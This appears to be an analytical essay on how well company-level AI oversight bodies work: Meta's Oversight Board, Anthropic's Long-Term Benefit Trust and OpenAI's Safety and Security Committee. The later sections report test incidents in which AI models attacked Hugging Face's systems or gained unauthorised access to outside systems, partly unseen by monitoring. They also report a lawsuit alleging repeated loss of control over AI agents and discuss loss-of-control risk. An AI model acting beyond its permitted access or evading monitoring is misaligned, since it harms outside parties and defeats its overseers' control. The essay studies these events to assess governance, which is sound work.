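In 2026 the board began to offer its experience to AI developers. In July it published research on models from Meta, Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google and OpenAI. MLex's *AI systems reinforce political censorship, Meta's Oversight Board says* (2026) reports that the models refused requests about repressive governments more than twice as often as requests about governments regarded as more democratic. *The Oversight Board says leading AI models might be restricting free expression* (Bell, 2026) describes the project as an attempt to extend the board's influence beyond Meta. The board could do this work without the companies' permission but had no power to make them respond.

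Yoshino and Lemos want AI companies to create oversight bodies with irrevocable funding, fixed terms, published decisions and a duty to act. Members could be removed only for cause, and companies would have to answer recommendations publicly, even when free to reject them. Yoshino and Lemos propose these bodies alongside legislation, which they call necessary but too slow to work alone. In *Tying Tech to the Mast*, Nossel (2026), another member of the Oversight Board, drew on her experience there to set out what effective AI oversight would require. The board then addressed AI developers in an open letter, *Yes, AI Requires Independent Oversight, But We Have To Design It Right* (2026).

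Engadget points out that the board's members have an obvious interest in finding new work, since other clients would make the board less dependent on Meta. Some AI companies had privately said they were open to the idea. But taking one on would require changes to the board's governing documents, which need Meta's consent, so the company under oversight can decide whether its overseers become less dependent on it. By April 2026 Meta had not agreed. Its reluctance is understandable, because it competes with these companies and has spent years briefing board members on how its systems work.

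## Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

The trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust can replace most of the company's directors, but they can't decide whether a particular model goes on sale. Meta's Oversight Board, by contrast, can order Meta to restore a post but has no say in who runs the company.

### One share and four board seats

The Trust began as a "Long-Term Benefit Committee" that Anthropic wrote into the documents for an early funding round in 2021. The company and its lawyers reworked the plan, and in 2023 it created Class T stock for the Trust alone to hold. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, reports that a reverse split in September 2026 reduced Class T to a single share. The share has no expiry date and pays nothing. Its main use is to let the trustees elect and remove four of the seven directors.

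The trustees gained this power in stages. Morley and colleagues write that the trustees were to elect one of five directors at first, then two, then three. Anthropic said it went slowly because it wanted time to correct an experimental structure and because it thought young companies often work best with few people to consult. An early version of the charter set the last step for 24 May 2027, or eight months after the board determined that the company had raised $6 billion, whichever came first.

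The Trust is legally a "purpose trust". An ordinary trust has beneficiaries, who can take a negligent trustee to court. A purpose trust instead serves an aim, in this case that Anthropic should balance profit against the responsible development of AI, so someone else must be able to enforce it. Morley and colleagues explain that the trust agreement gives this right to the company and to groups of stockholders who have held enough stock for long enough. The trustees may one day have to oppose these same parties. The agreement gives no such right to members of the public who think the trustees have neglected the mission.

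### What the trustees learn, and from whom

The trustees choose their successors, but they must first consult Anthropic's directors and chief executive and consider their views. They also rely on the company for resources. Under an agreement that Morley and colleagues helped draft, they can ask for any resources or information reasonably appropriate to the Trust's purpose. The company may refuse some requests, for example to protect customers' confidential information or because the effort would clearly outweigh the benefit. This right is generous, but it is less useful against dangers that nobody has mentioned to the trustees, because they need to know what to ask for.

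The charter partly makes up for that by requiring Anthropic to notify the Trust before certain major steps. loops (2026), in *Anthropic's corporate structure*, a forum post on the charter as amended in September, gives the examples of transferring a sufficiently capable model and transferring a majority of the company's shares. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a translated *Wall Street Journal* article, describes the Trust as able to block major decisions, but the notice provisions give the trustees no veto, only time to act through the directors they have elected.

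Anthropic's safety framework gives the trustees a more regular role. Under earlier versions, the company consulted them before the board approved changes to the framework. It also sent them reports on a model's dangerous capabilities and safeguards before releasing it. A June 2026 blog post by thesythesis.ai, in *The Filing*, adds that the Trust can request an external review of the company's risk reports. These rights give the trustees information while it can still affect decisions, but none of them requires the trustees' consent for a release.

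### Choosing directors and releasing models

The prospectus for Anthropic's stock market listing denies the Trust and its trustees any authority over day-to-day management or strategy, according to *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026). The board supervises the executives, who decide with their staff how to train and deploy Claude.

It is less clear who makes the final decision about a dangerous model. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *As Anthropic Goes Public*, found no clear answer in the prospectus. Kevin Frazier, a law scholar at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker he didn't think he had seen any explicit mandate for deferring to the board on such questions.

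Suppose the trustees read a report three weeks before a release and conclude that the model is too dangerous. They can tell management and the board. If management goes ahead anyway, the trustees need the directors they elected to vote to stop it. If one of those directors disagrees, the trustees must remove and replace that person before the release. The trustees cannot give directors orders, because the directors of a PBC have their own legal duties.

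The Trust is better suited to correcting a management that neglects safety year after year, which is closer to its intended purpose. In 2023 Anthropic wrote that it expected the trustees to stay out of ordinary commercial strategy and focus on long-term questions, such as whether the company's leaders had good reason to test models for catastrophic risks instead of rushing to be first to market. Unlike OpenAI's SSC, the Trust cannot halt a release.

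The trustees' choice of directors affects safety decisions through one standing body, the board's safety and risk committee. *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters story carried by KSL, names the committee's members as Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former official in Donald Trump's White House. Both hold seats that the Trust fills.

### The founders' 50.1%

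Anthropic became a publicly traded company on 19 November 2026, with five classes of stock.

| Class | Who holds it | Economic rights | Votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, the founders and other investors | Yes | One per share, but never more than 49.9% of the general vote in total |
| E | Employees other than the founders | No | Certain limited matters |
| F | A company owned by the seven co-founders | No | 50.1% of the general vote |
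| N | Mainly business partners, including Amazon and Google | Yes | None, unless the law requires it |
| T | The Trust | No | Elects and removes four of the seven directors |

The general vote decides most stockholder matters, including the election of the three directors that the Trust does not elect. Issuing new stock doesn't dilute the founders' single Class F share. Each founder has pledged to give away 80% of their holding in Anthropic, and Lichtenberg notes that they could give away 98% and still have a say over the controlling vote. If no majority of the founders agrees on how to use the Class F share, its votes are split in the same proportions as those of Class A holders. The share ceases to exist once the founders' joint company has had fewer than three founders for 90 days.

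The trustees and the founders can therefore together elect every director. In 2023 Anthropic created a board seat for its investors to fill, so that their views would be represented. Since the listing, outside investors have had no seat they can fill against the founders' wishes.

Morley and colleagues present the Trust as a way to commit the company to safety while it earns profits for investors. Anthropic called it "a different kind of stockholder", to which most of the directors would have to answer. But even without the Trust, the founders' share would now stop outside investors from voting out the management. The founders would then elect all seven directors, so most of the Trust's remaining value depends on whether the four directors it elects would restrain the founders.

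Commentators on the listing disagree about that. Frazier told Stokel-Walker that the structure was one of the most interesting experiments in corporate governance he had seen, but also "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals" who serve as trustees. He thought the founders' role in choosing the first trustees might help preserve the mission or might raise doubts about the trustees' independence. The blogger Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, expects the founders largely to run the company while they stay, and the Trust to take over once enough of them have left. The Trust looks stronger if one counts board seats, because four directors can outvote three. However, directors who never vote against the founders would not be much of a check, and board minutes are private.

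The Trust has also weakened an ordinary safeguard, the independent committee that nominates directors. Because the Trust elects most of the board, Nasdaq's rules treat Anthropic as a "controlled company", which does not need such a committee. KSL reports that Anthropic has used this exemption to put Daniela Amodei, its president and co-founder, on its nominating committee.

None of these voting rules protects Anthropic from pressure by its suppliers. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) describes contracts under which the chip company Broadcom lends Anthropic up to $42 billion to cover the rent on its chips, and Google can tie $30 billion of funding to revenue targets. Google's Class N shares carry no ordinary vote, but if Anthropic delayed a model, it could miss its revenue targets and have less money for the next one. The *Harvard Law Review*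 chapter on "superstakeholders" described this kind of pressure. A trustee who wanted a delay would have to persuade the board that it was worth the cost.

### Who could override the trustees

The longest-running argument about the Trust is over whether stockholders can get rid of it. Stein-Perlman (2024), in *Maybe Anthropic’s Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, pointed out that stockholders could apparently overrule, change or abolish it, and that Anthropic had not shown publicly that the trustees could act against stockholders' wishes.

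That worry came partly from Anthropic's own announcement. Anthropic had described "failsafe" provisions that let a large enough supermajority of stockholders change the Trust without the trustees' consent. It reasoned that a new structure should be hard to undo, but that nobody was likely to get it right the first time. The required supermajority would rise as the trustees gained power. Morley and colleagues listed three ways to make a major change:

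- The trustees and the stockholders agree to it.
- The trustees and the directors agree to it, but only until the trustees gain the power to elect a majority of the board.
- A supermajority of stockholders imposes it.

If those rules still hold, the second route has closed, which leaves stockholders with a part in every major change.

Later documents settled some of the dispute. In the September charter, loops found nothing that would let other stockholders override the Trust. Converting the Trust's share into ordinary stock would require the Trust's own consent and supermajorities of several other classes. Any override therefore had to be in the trust agreement, which Anthropic had not yet published. Rijo notes that the company published its trust and founder agreements on 26 October as exhibits to the prospectus. After a close reading of the filing, Mowshowitz concluded that the founders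 can overrule the Trust if the employees join them.

Stein-Perlman was therefore right that an override exists, but outside investors now have much less chance of using it. The Class A shares together can never reach half of the general vote. The founders and staff are best placed to overrule the trustees.

It is hard to say whether that is an improvement. Many people join Anthropic because they care about safety, and a founder who wanted to abolish the Trust for bad reasons would have to win them over. But Anthropic's staff also have a financial interest in its success, as OpenAI's did in 2023, when they had to threaten to resign as they pushed for Sam Altman's return. If directors chosen by the trustees ever dismissed a popular chief executive of Anthropic, the staff might be able to help reverse the decision by voting their Class E stock, which they lose if they go to work for a rival.

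Fried and Reiter, who worry about guardians doing too much, have the opposite view of the override. Fortune (2026) reports that in their paper they prefer Anthropic's model to OpenAI's, and that the main difference is the investors' power to terminate the Trust. They think this power limits the harm that misguided trustees could do. Founders and staff are unlikely to unite against the trustees over a routine disagreement. The override therefore probably matters most in the kind of crisis that Anthropic largely set up the Trust to handle, one that threatens the company's income or its leaders' jobs.

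Anthropic has also planned for the Class T share ending up with someone who does not support its mission. According to KSL, the directors would still have to follow the provisions on the company's public benefit purpose. The public would then have roughly the protection that the PBC form alone provides.

### Slow appointments and an empty chair

The trustees have been slow to use their main power, which is to elect directors. The original plan was for the committee that preceded the Trust to elect its first director in 2023, but the Trust's first director, the software executive Jay Kreps, joined in 2024. Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix, followed in 2025 and Liddell early in 2026. Narasimhan's appointment on 14 April 2026 gave the Trust four directors out of seven. Anthropic had raised well over $6 billion by the end of 2024, so the trustees probably had the right to a majority for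 some time before they used it.

The Trust's majority on the board lasted only a few weeks. Kreps resigned in May, presumably because of a conflict of interest, and loops reports that his seat was still empty on 7 October. That left three directors chosen by the Trust and three chosen by other stockholders. Under the September charter, the chief executive breaks a tie. If the two groups had disagreed over a release that summer, Dario Amodei would have had the deciding vote, unless he had a conflict of interest. The trustees could have restored their majority at any time by filling the seat.

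Readers of Anthropic's 2023 announcement might also have expected different directors from the Trust. Chris Liddell and his colleagues come from streaming, pharmaceuticals and government, while the prospectus describes the trustees as having expertise in AI safety, among other fields. Of the first five trustees, Paul Christiano was the clearest example of that expertise, having founded a research centre on AI alignment. He has since left the Trust and joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation.

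Only the chair, Neil Buddy Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative, remains from the original five trustees. The others in October 2026 were Richard Fontaine, who heads a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve, who joined that summer; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard astrophysicist. They have experience running large institutions, and Bernanke had to act quickly under pressure during the 2008 financial crisis. But none of the four made a career in AI safety. This helps explain why Mowshowitz thinks the Trust looks like a good governance body and not an AI safety body, and it weakens the supporters' argument from expertise. The trustees can ask for technical advice, but much of it would come from the staff of the company they oversee.

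The Trust has also had vacancies. Kahn (2026) reports in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust* that Stubbs filled one of two empty seats when Anthropic announced his appointment on 21 October. Until then, five days before Anthropic filed its prospectus, three trustees had been choosing most of the company's board.

The other seat had been empty since August, when Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of the California Supreme Court, left the Trust to become Anthropic's first chief global affairs officer. There is no evidence that he went easy on the company as a trustee, and someone who has studied its risks from the outside may well do the new job better. But the remaining trustees have now seen one of their number move into a senior job at the company. They hold no stake in Anthropic, but a trustee who hopes for a similar job has a financial reason not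 to annoy its management. Because terms last only one year, some trustees may spend much of their time in office thinking about what to do next. A rule that former trustees must wait several years before working for the company would remove most of the doubt about their independence.

### What the Trust's silence can show

No public record shows the Trust stopping, delaying or changing a decision at Anthropic. Its visible acts are the appointments it has made. The trustees elect most of Anthropic's board but have said little in public. Shah comments when a new trustee joins, and the company's first annual Public Benefit Report, in which it assesses its own progress, ends with two pages from the trustees (Anthropic, 2026).

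Three years without a public clash between the Trust and management is only weak evidence that the Trust does nothing. Trustees who read a worrying report may raise it privately and get what they want, and managers who expect questions may delay a model before anyone asks. Suppose an active Trust would have had a 20% chance of a public clash in that time, and a passive one a 5% chance. Someone who initially thought the two equally likely should still believe there is about a 46% chance that the Trust is active. These numbers are invented, but the result would not change much unless an active Trust would very probably have clashed with management in public.

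The lack of public disclosure also limits what lawmakers can learn from the Trust. Publishing a yearly count of how often the trustees requested information and how often management refused would help lawmakers and reveal few commercial secrets.

Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's prospectus as ruling out a slowdown in frontier development unless the whole industry joins in, and as making the use of AI to speed up AI research central to the company's business plan. Both choices weigh competition against long-term safety, the kind of question Anthropic created the Trust to consider. The trustees may have argued against these choices, agreed with them or never discussed them, and knowing which would help in judging the Trust's value.

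## OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee

OpenAI's nonprofit board dismissed Sam Altman on 17 November 2023 and within five days agreed to reinstate him. Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, two of the directors who had voted him out, then left the board. A third, Adam D'Angelo, stayed and later joined the Safety and Security Committee. The committee can delay a model's release but, unlike the old board, can't dismiss the chief executive.

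### What the 2023 crisis was about

OpenAI's new directors hired the law firm WilmerHale to conduct an independent review of Sam Altman's removal. According to the summary OpenAI published in March 2024, the review attributed the removal to a breakdown in trust, not to concerns about safety, the pace of development or OpenAI's finances. WilmerHale also concluded that the previous directors had acted within their authority, but that Altman's conduct had not required them to remove him.

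In *The Economist* in May 2024, Toner and McCauley wrote that "self-governance cannot reliably withstand the pressure of profit incentives" and called on governments to regulate the industry. Bret Taylor, who chairs the new board, and fellow director Larry Summers disagreed in the same magazine, citing the review.

The two accounts conflict less than they seem to, because they address different questions. WilmerHale examined why the board had dismissed Altman, while Toner and McCauley asked whether a board like theirs could hold a company to its mission. Although the dispute began over honesty, the directors' defeat can still suggest that such a board could not.

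Trust and safety are also hard to separate, because part-time directors learn about safety tests largely from management. Toner said on a podcast that month that Altman had repeatedly given the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes, and that the directors had learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter. If that is right, the old board was poorly informed well before its lack of power became clear.

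### What the restructuring agreements added

The first version of the SSC, an advisory committee that included Altman, would have solved neither problem. OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024) announced in September that the SSC would become an independent oversight committee under Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, and Altman left the committee. OpenAI made this change voluntarily, so it was also free to reverse it.

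The restructuring agreements of October 2025 took away most of that freedom. Neither side can end the California agreement alone, and Delaware's terms are much the same. Under the California Attorney General's agreement, directors dealing with safety and security must consider only OpenAI's mission, and "may not consider the pecuniary interests of stockholders or any other interest". The ordinary rule for public benefit corporations lets directors weigh profit too.

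The rule excludes financial considerations but not competitive ones. OpenAI's mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI about as capable as people across most work, benefits all of humanity. A director who believes the world will be safer if OpenAI builds AGI first can vote for a risky release without considering stockholders.

The SSC can require safeguards, including halting a release, even where the company's own risk thresholds would allow the model to be released. This lets it respond to dangers that nobody anticipated when the thresholds were set. The agreement also promises the committee "an effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security, set out in a contract between the Foundation and the company. California gets a copy of that contract but the public doesn't, and Not For Private Gain objects that outsiders therefore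 can't tell which decisions count as safety decisions.

The committee's chair may not serve as a director of the commercial company but can attend all its board and committee meetings. The company must also give the chair everything it regularly shares with its directors, and anything else it gives them about AI safety. This is a better guarantee of information than the old board had, but it covers only what management has decided to tell the directors.

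The attorneys general are entitled to meetings and advance notice. In California, senior company staff must be available to meet with the attorney general every quarter, and members of the Foundation's Mission & Strategy Committee twice a year, but the agreement does not require anyone from the SSC to attend. The Foundation must give the attorney general 21 days' notice before it consents to certain corporate changes, and the attorney general can hire experts at the Foundation's expense to examine the changes.

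| Event | SSC's power | What the California agreement gives the attorney general |
|---|---|---|
| Release of a model | Can require safeguards or halt it | No notice |
| Safety failure during testing | Can review the company's practices and require safeguards | No specific notice |
| Material change to the SSC's authority | None of its own | Advance notice |
| Change of control or of the company's mission | None of its own | 21 days' notice |

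The state therefore gets advance notice of threats to OpenAI's structure, but relies on the committee to identify dangers from OpenAI's models. This division of labour is sensible for an office with few AI specialists, but if the committee misses a danger, the agreement provides no separate warning to the state.

### Who decides first

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets out a different order of events. Staff test a model, and the Safety Advisory Group recommends what to do. The chief executive or a designee then decides whether to release the model and whether to accept any remaining risk. The SSC can review that decision and ask for reports, and the board can reverse it.

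If the committee says nothing, a model can't be released under a true approval right, but under the framework the chief executive's decision stands until somebody overturns it. Overturning a launch that staff and customers are expecting is much harder than withholding approval. Kolter has spoken of the committee asking for data before its "final review", which suggests that in practice it looks at models before release, but the published rules don't guarantee this. Not For Private Gain notes that by September 2026 OpenAI had still not updated them to mention the committee's power to halt a release, or even that the committee now belongs to the nonprofit.

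More seriously, the framework set out no safeguards for models at its highest level of danger, "critical", because OpenAI intended to add them before any model reached that level. In August 2026 the company judged that Astra, a model then in development, might have critical capabilities in cybersecurity. It said it would update the framework, and meanwhile it tightened security and slowed some of the work. If the committee had reviewed Astra that month, it would have had no agreed standard to judge it by. The committee's power to ignore the thresholds is useful in this situation, but its members then need to know enough to form their own view.

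### The delays that Kolter described

The best evidence that the SSC has any effect is Kolter's testimony in May 2026 in *Musk v. Altman*, the case in which Elon Musk accused OpenAI of abandoning its nonprofit mission. Kolter said there were "two times where we sort of formally requested a delay of models". He said the committee had also delayed models on many other occasions by asking for information or more data, and that nobody had pushed back.

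This sworn testimony describes specific uses of the committee's power, which is more than anyone has shown publicly for Anthropic's Trust. It partly answers Robert Weissman's complaint that the nonprofit's control was illusory. The informal delays may matter most. A committee can quietly slow a release by saying it isn't ready to review the model, and managers who expect such questions will probably run more tests beforehand.

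Nobody has published the dates, the models, the length of the delays or the reasons for them. From Kolter's words, a delay could have been a week's wait for a missing document or a month's wait over a dangerous capability. The testimony was also in OpenAI's interest, because the company was defending itself against the accusation that its nonprofit had lost control.

The lack of pushback is also hard to interpret. It could mean that management respects the committee, or that the committee has only asked for things management could easily accept. The old board also met little resistance until it removed the chief executive, which staff and investors cared about. A short delay is a much smaller demand, so the committee can use that power more often. The real test would be a request to delay a flagship model by several months while a competitor was about to launch, and there is no public record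 of the SSC making one.

### What the committee knew in July 2026

During tests by OpenAI in July 2026, some of its models attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. In *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*, OpenAI calls the attack the most severe activity of its kind that it has identified from its models.

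The SSC's known role starts afterwards. Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026) reports that an OpenAI spokesperson promised a thorough review with outside advisers and "oversight from our Safety and Security Committee". Whether the committee knew anything earlier is not public.

Not For Private Gain uses OpenAI's disclosures and press reports to reconstruct decisions that the committee had reason to know about. On 27 June, staff linked suspicious activity to the tests but advised that stopping them "was not required". On 7 July, after a related failure and a repair, OpenAI resumed testing. It did not realise that its models were behind the attack until about a week later, after Hugging Face had announced the attack. OpenAI has since acknowledged that one of its main monitoring tools did not run on these tests.

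Perhaps nobody told the committee about the warnings in June. It would then have lacked information that the company had, as Meta's Oversight Board did over the special treatment of prominent users. Perhaps staff told the committee and it agreed to let testing continue, which would be a failure of judgment. Or the committee may have asked for precautions that proved too weak. The first explanation seems most likely to me, since staff did not think the activity serious enough to stop a test and would have had little reason to report it to a group of part-time directors.

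The committee's best-known power, its authority over releases, did not apply here because OpenAI was not releasing anything. Its remit does include testing practices, since it covers both the development and deployment of models. But a group that does most of its work around launches will usually first see a model late in development, and this harm occurred earlier.

Afterwards, OpenAI paused one kind of training for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold until restarting it on 28 August, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI has not said publicly who asked for the pause, but if the SSC demanded it, this would be the strongest example so far of an embedded body changing a costly decision.

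That summer, Anthropic and Meta both found that their models had gained unauthorised access to outside systems during tests, though Not For Private Gain describes OpenAI's case as the most serious. Anthropic has the Trust and Meta has no comparable body for AI, so these incidents give little reason to think that having an oversight body made a difference.

### Part-time members and shared directors

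The SSC's members are all part-time directors, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the committee has any staff of its own. The Foundation made its first full-time hires only in March 2026, mostly to give away money, and by September it still had no chief executive. At the Musk trial, Taylor called the nonprofit a "grantmaking organization" and described the commercial company as the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety".

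This looks more like a choice than a constraint. The California Attorney General's agreement requires the company to supply the Foundation with staff, technology and other resources free of charge, and the Foundation's board decides if the two disagree about what the Foundation reasonably needs. Its directors could therefore ask for a dozen safety analysts at any time. But analysts on loan from the company would still depend on it for their careers, an arrangement that went wrong with Boeing's certification staff.

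The committee also relies on work by the company's safety teams, which have been shrinking or moving. OpenAI dissolved its Preparedness team, which had studied catastrophic risks, and gave the work to other groups. The *OpenAI Report Card*, a review by critics of the agreements' first year, dates this change to just before the July incident. An AI-generated summary in OECD's *OpenAI Disbands AI Risk Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past Incident* (2026) dates it to afterwards. The order affects how much blame the reorganisation might deserve, but in either case the SSC lost an obvious team to send its questions to.

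Nine of the Foundation's 11 directors also sit on the commercial company's board. The Foundation appoints that board and can remove its members, so these nine people mostly supervise themselves. In September 2024 the SSC consisted of Kolter, D'Angelo, Nicole Seligman and Paul Nakasone, a retired general. All except Kolter now sit on both boards. D'Angelo runs Quora, a major OpenAI customer through its chatbot platform, and the *OpenAI Report Card* lists him among the people with a personal stake in Cerebras, which signed a $20 billion contract with OpenAI.

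Under the mission-only rule, such directors may not consider those interests when they make safety decisions. The rule is a good one, but nobody can see what a director was thinking, and people are often unaware of their own bias. The agreement also provides for yearly training on directors' duties, which the commercial company's chief compliance officer helps deliver.

### Paul Christiano's appointment

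The agreement gave OpenAI a year to have a second director who serves only the nonprofit. It met the deadline with about six weeks to spare by appointing Paul Christiano on 9 September 2026. (The text asks for a "current" director, which might have meant someone already on the board in 2025, but even the *OpenAI Report Card* accepts that Christiano counts.)

Christiano, the former trustee of Anthropic's Trust, led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021. The OpenAI Foundation announced that he would join the SSC and observe the commercial company's board without a vote. His appointment gives the committee a second member who has no duty to stockholders and adds technical knowledge of how models might escape control, though he is only one part-time director.

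He is also a senior technical adviser at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government body that evaluates frontier models. The Foundation says that, to avoid a conflict of interest, he will recuse himself there from everything to do with OpenAI and from all model evaluations. This prevents him from helping to grade his own company or its rivals, but it also means that the government can no longer use one of the field's best-known experts for the center's main task. When few people have the right skills, an embedded body can unintentionally weaken public oversight by hiring one of them.

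Christiano does not think company oversight is enough. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) writes that the industry, including OpenAI, is not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He believes that reducing it that far would take domestic and international coordination. He joined the board because he thinks a developer can still do a great deal alone, such as slowing down when necessary and sharing evidence about its safeguards. He adds that the rest of the world should judge OpenAI by "externally verifiable behavior and results".

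He puts the risk of catastrophic loss of control at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three, and warns that these are rough personal estimates. Taken at face value, they place 11 of the 15 percentage points in the second and third years. The committee would have to provide most of the oversight in the first year, when few new laws could take effect. After that, a delay in legislation would be very damaging, and a committee at one company could not make up for it.

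### The missing annual report

OpenAI also promised to publish a report at least once a year on progress towards its mission. It had not published one when Not For Private Gain released its review in September, and it does not appear to have done so since, although the restructuring's first anniversary passed in late October. The agreement gives no exact date, so the company may argue that it still has time. Anthropic, which made no such promise to a state, has published its first report.

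This report is the only regular public disclosure in the agreement, but the agreement does not require it to mention the SSC. Not For Private Gain wants the report to cover when the committee used its powers, how it learned of incidents and what staff it has. Those facts would settle much of the argument about whether the committee works.

### California's lawsuit

When OpenAI's restructuring went through, *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI's Recapitalization Plan* (2025) presented the concessions as ensuring that "safety will be prioritized". In September 2026, California Attorney General Rob Bonta announced an investigation. He served a subpoena at the end of that month and sued the company on 16 November.

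The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* names both the commercial company and the OpenAI Foundation as defendants. It relies on the state's Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and on public nuisance law, which covers harm to rights that a whole community shares. Neither of these broad laws was written for AI or depends on the restructuring agreement.

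According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), the state wants a judge to order OpenAI to stop the alleged practices and remove the danger to the public. It also wants OpenAI to repay money it obtained improperly, give up related profits and pay $2,500 for each violation by each defendant. If a court counted 80 violations by each of the two defendants, the penalties would total $400,000, which is trivial for a company that investors valued at $852 billion in March. A court could reach a far larger sum by counting differently, for example by the number of customers misled. But the court orders probably matter more than the penalties, because they could bind OpenAI's testing practices for years.

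California alleges that OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment, ignored or missed warning signs in the weeks before the attack, and broke its own internal policies. It also alleges that OpenAI misled the public about how closely it supervised such tests. The state says the company admitted losing control of its AI agents (systems that act with little human direction) more than 80 times during testing but had disclosed only 27 such incidents. *California is suing OpenAI over its 'rogue' AI agent hack* (Lecher, 2026) quotes Bonta's charge that the company tested a dangerous product "without proper oversight or safety procedures". "Oversight" here seems to mean the monitoring of models by staff and software, not the work of the SSC.

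*California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the state also alleges OpenAI answered its subpoenas with little more than public information, blog posts and redacted messages. This allegation bears more directly on whether inside and outside oversight can help each other. The restructuring agreement had promised the attorney general "timely information" for their regular meetings. If the allegation is true, a year of those meetings had not made the company forthcoming when the state subpoenaed it.

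OpenAI rejects this account. In *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026), a company spokesperson says the suit singles OpenAI out over a problem every major AI lab has identified. The company points to the technical report it published, an independent report it commissioned and stronger safeguards, and says it has worked constructively with Bonta's office. No court has yet ruled on any of the allegations.

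The state summarises its case in the opening pages of the complaint without mentioning the SSC. It includes a sentence about the risk of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term", which it attributes to current and former OpenAI employees. The sentence matches word for word Christiano's statement on joining the committee. California therefore appears to be using a committee member's public warning as evidence that OpenAI understood the danger.

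A private group, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, had gone to court first, in September, as Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*. OpenAI calls the suit meritless. Some of the group's staff helped write the Not For Private Gain report, so the report's criticism of the SSC comes partly from people now suing the company.

### Whether the committee and the state worked together

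OpenAI disclosed the incident on 21 July, and California sued less than four months later. That is quick for a public agency, and it weakens the supporters' claim that only insiders can act fast enough. But the lawsuit came after the harm, and a judgment could take years. The SSC is supposed to intervene before harm occurs, though nobody has shown that it did in this case.

The July incident does not prove that the committee is useless. INPO and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission both missed the corrosion at Davis-Besse, and few people concluded that American reactors would be safer without them. Kolter's testimony is decent evidence that the SSC has delayed some models, and those delays may have prevented harm that nobody will ever hear about. The incident does show that the committee's protection did not reliably extend to testing, because the committee either did not know what was happening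 or did not act on what it knew.

The evidence for cooperation is even weaker. Under full cooperation, the SSC would have learned of the warnings in June, pressed management to stop, and told the attorney general if management refused. Braithwaite's enforced self-regulation would require that last step, but the agreement does not. As far as the public record shows, the state and the committee acted separately, and the state used laws it would have had without the SSC.

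There is little sign of displacement here either, at least in enforcement. Bonta helped to design the committee's legal protection and then sued the nonprofit it belongs to, so the committee did not stop him from taking action. But in 2025 the attorneys general agreed not to oppose the restructuring in return for the SSC's powers and other concessions. If OpenAI had not offered such a committee, they might have held out for something stronger or gone to court to block the deal. Even then, charity law alone could have done little more than preserve the old nonprofit structure.

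Almost everything the public knows about how the SSC uses its powers already comes from litigation, through Kolter's testimony in a case that Musk brought for other reasons. Because the Foundation is a defendant in California's case, the state's lawyers can seek the committee's minutes and question its members under oath. Such inquiries may make members more cautious about what they write down, but they are also the most likely way for anyone outside OpenAI to learn when the committee first heard about the warnings in June.

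## Outside assessors working inside the companies

OpenAI's SSC has only part-time members, who rely on the company for most of what they know about its models. In the second half of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI began letting people from other organisations work inside their companies. These embedded assessors can't stop a release, but they can see far more than ordinary outside testers and publish at least some of what they find.

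### Why testing a finished model comes too late

Outsiders used to test models mainly in the weeks before release. OpenAI has given early versions to outside teams since GPT-4, and each team used its own methods to judge a particular capability. The teams often had to hurry. TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test* reports that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, complained about how little time it had with o3. METR added that testing capabilities before release was "not a sufficient risk management strategy by itself".

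The main problem is that companies use their models internally long before selling them, and more time would not fix that. A check timed to a release would have come too late for the July attack on Hugging Face.

Assessors also can't check some safety claims by testing only the finished model. Apollo Research, which studies whether models deceive their developers, wants to check two such claims at OpenAI: that training did not reward models for working against the company, and that models have not tried to do so during internal use. It needs training records for the first and logs of staff use for the second. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) similarly argues that embedded evaluators can watch a model develop, follow the decisions about it and question employees directly.

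Companies had already let METR examine their most capable internal models and a wide range of private information for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. The schedule was not tied to model releases, and the companies approved which non-public facts METR could disclose.

### The September pledges and the White House accord

On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for slower AI development. An Anthropic researcher had resigned that week with a public warning that the company and OpenAI were "gambling with our lives". Amodei committed Anthropic to hosting independent evaluators permanently. The evaluators would have the same access as the company's own risk-assessment teams and could publish without its editorial control, according to *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company* (Nolan, 2026). Amodei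 wanted every frontier developer to do the same.

Sam Altman made a matching promise for OpenAI the same day, offering evaluators "employee-like access".

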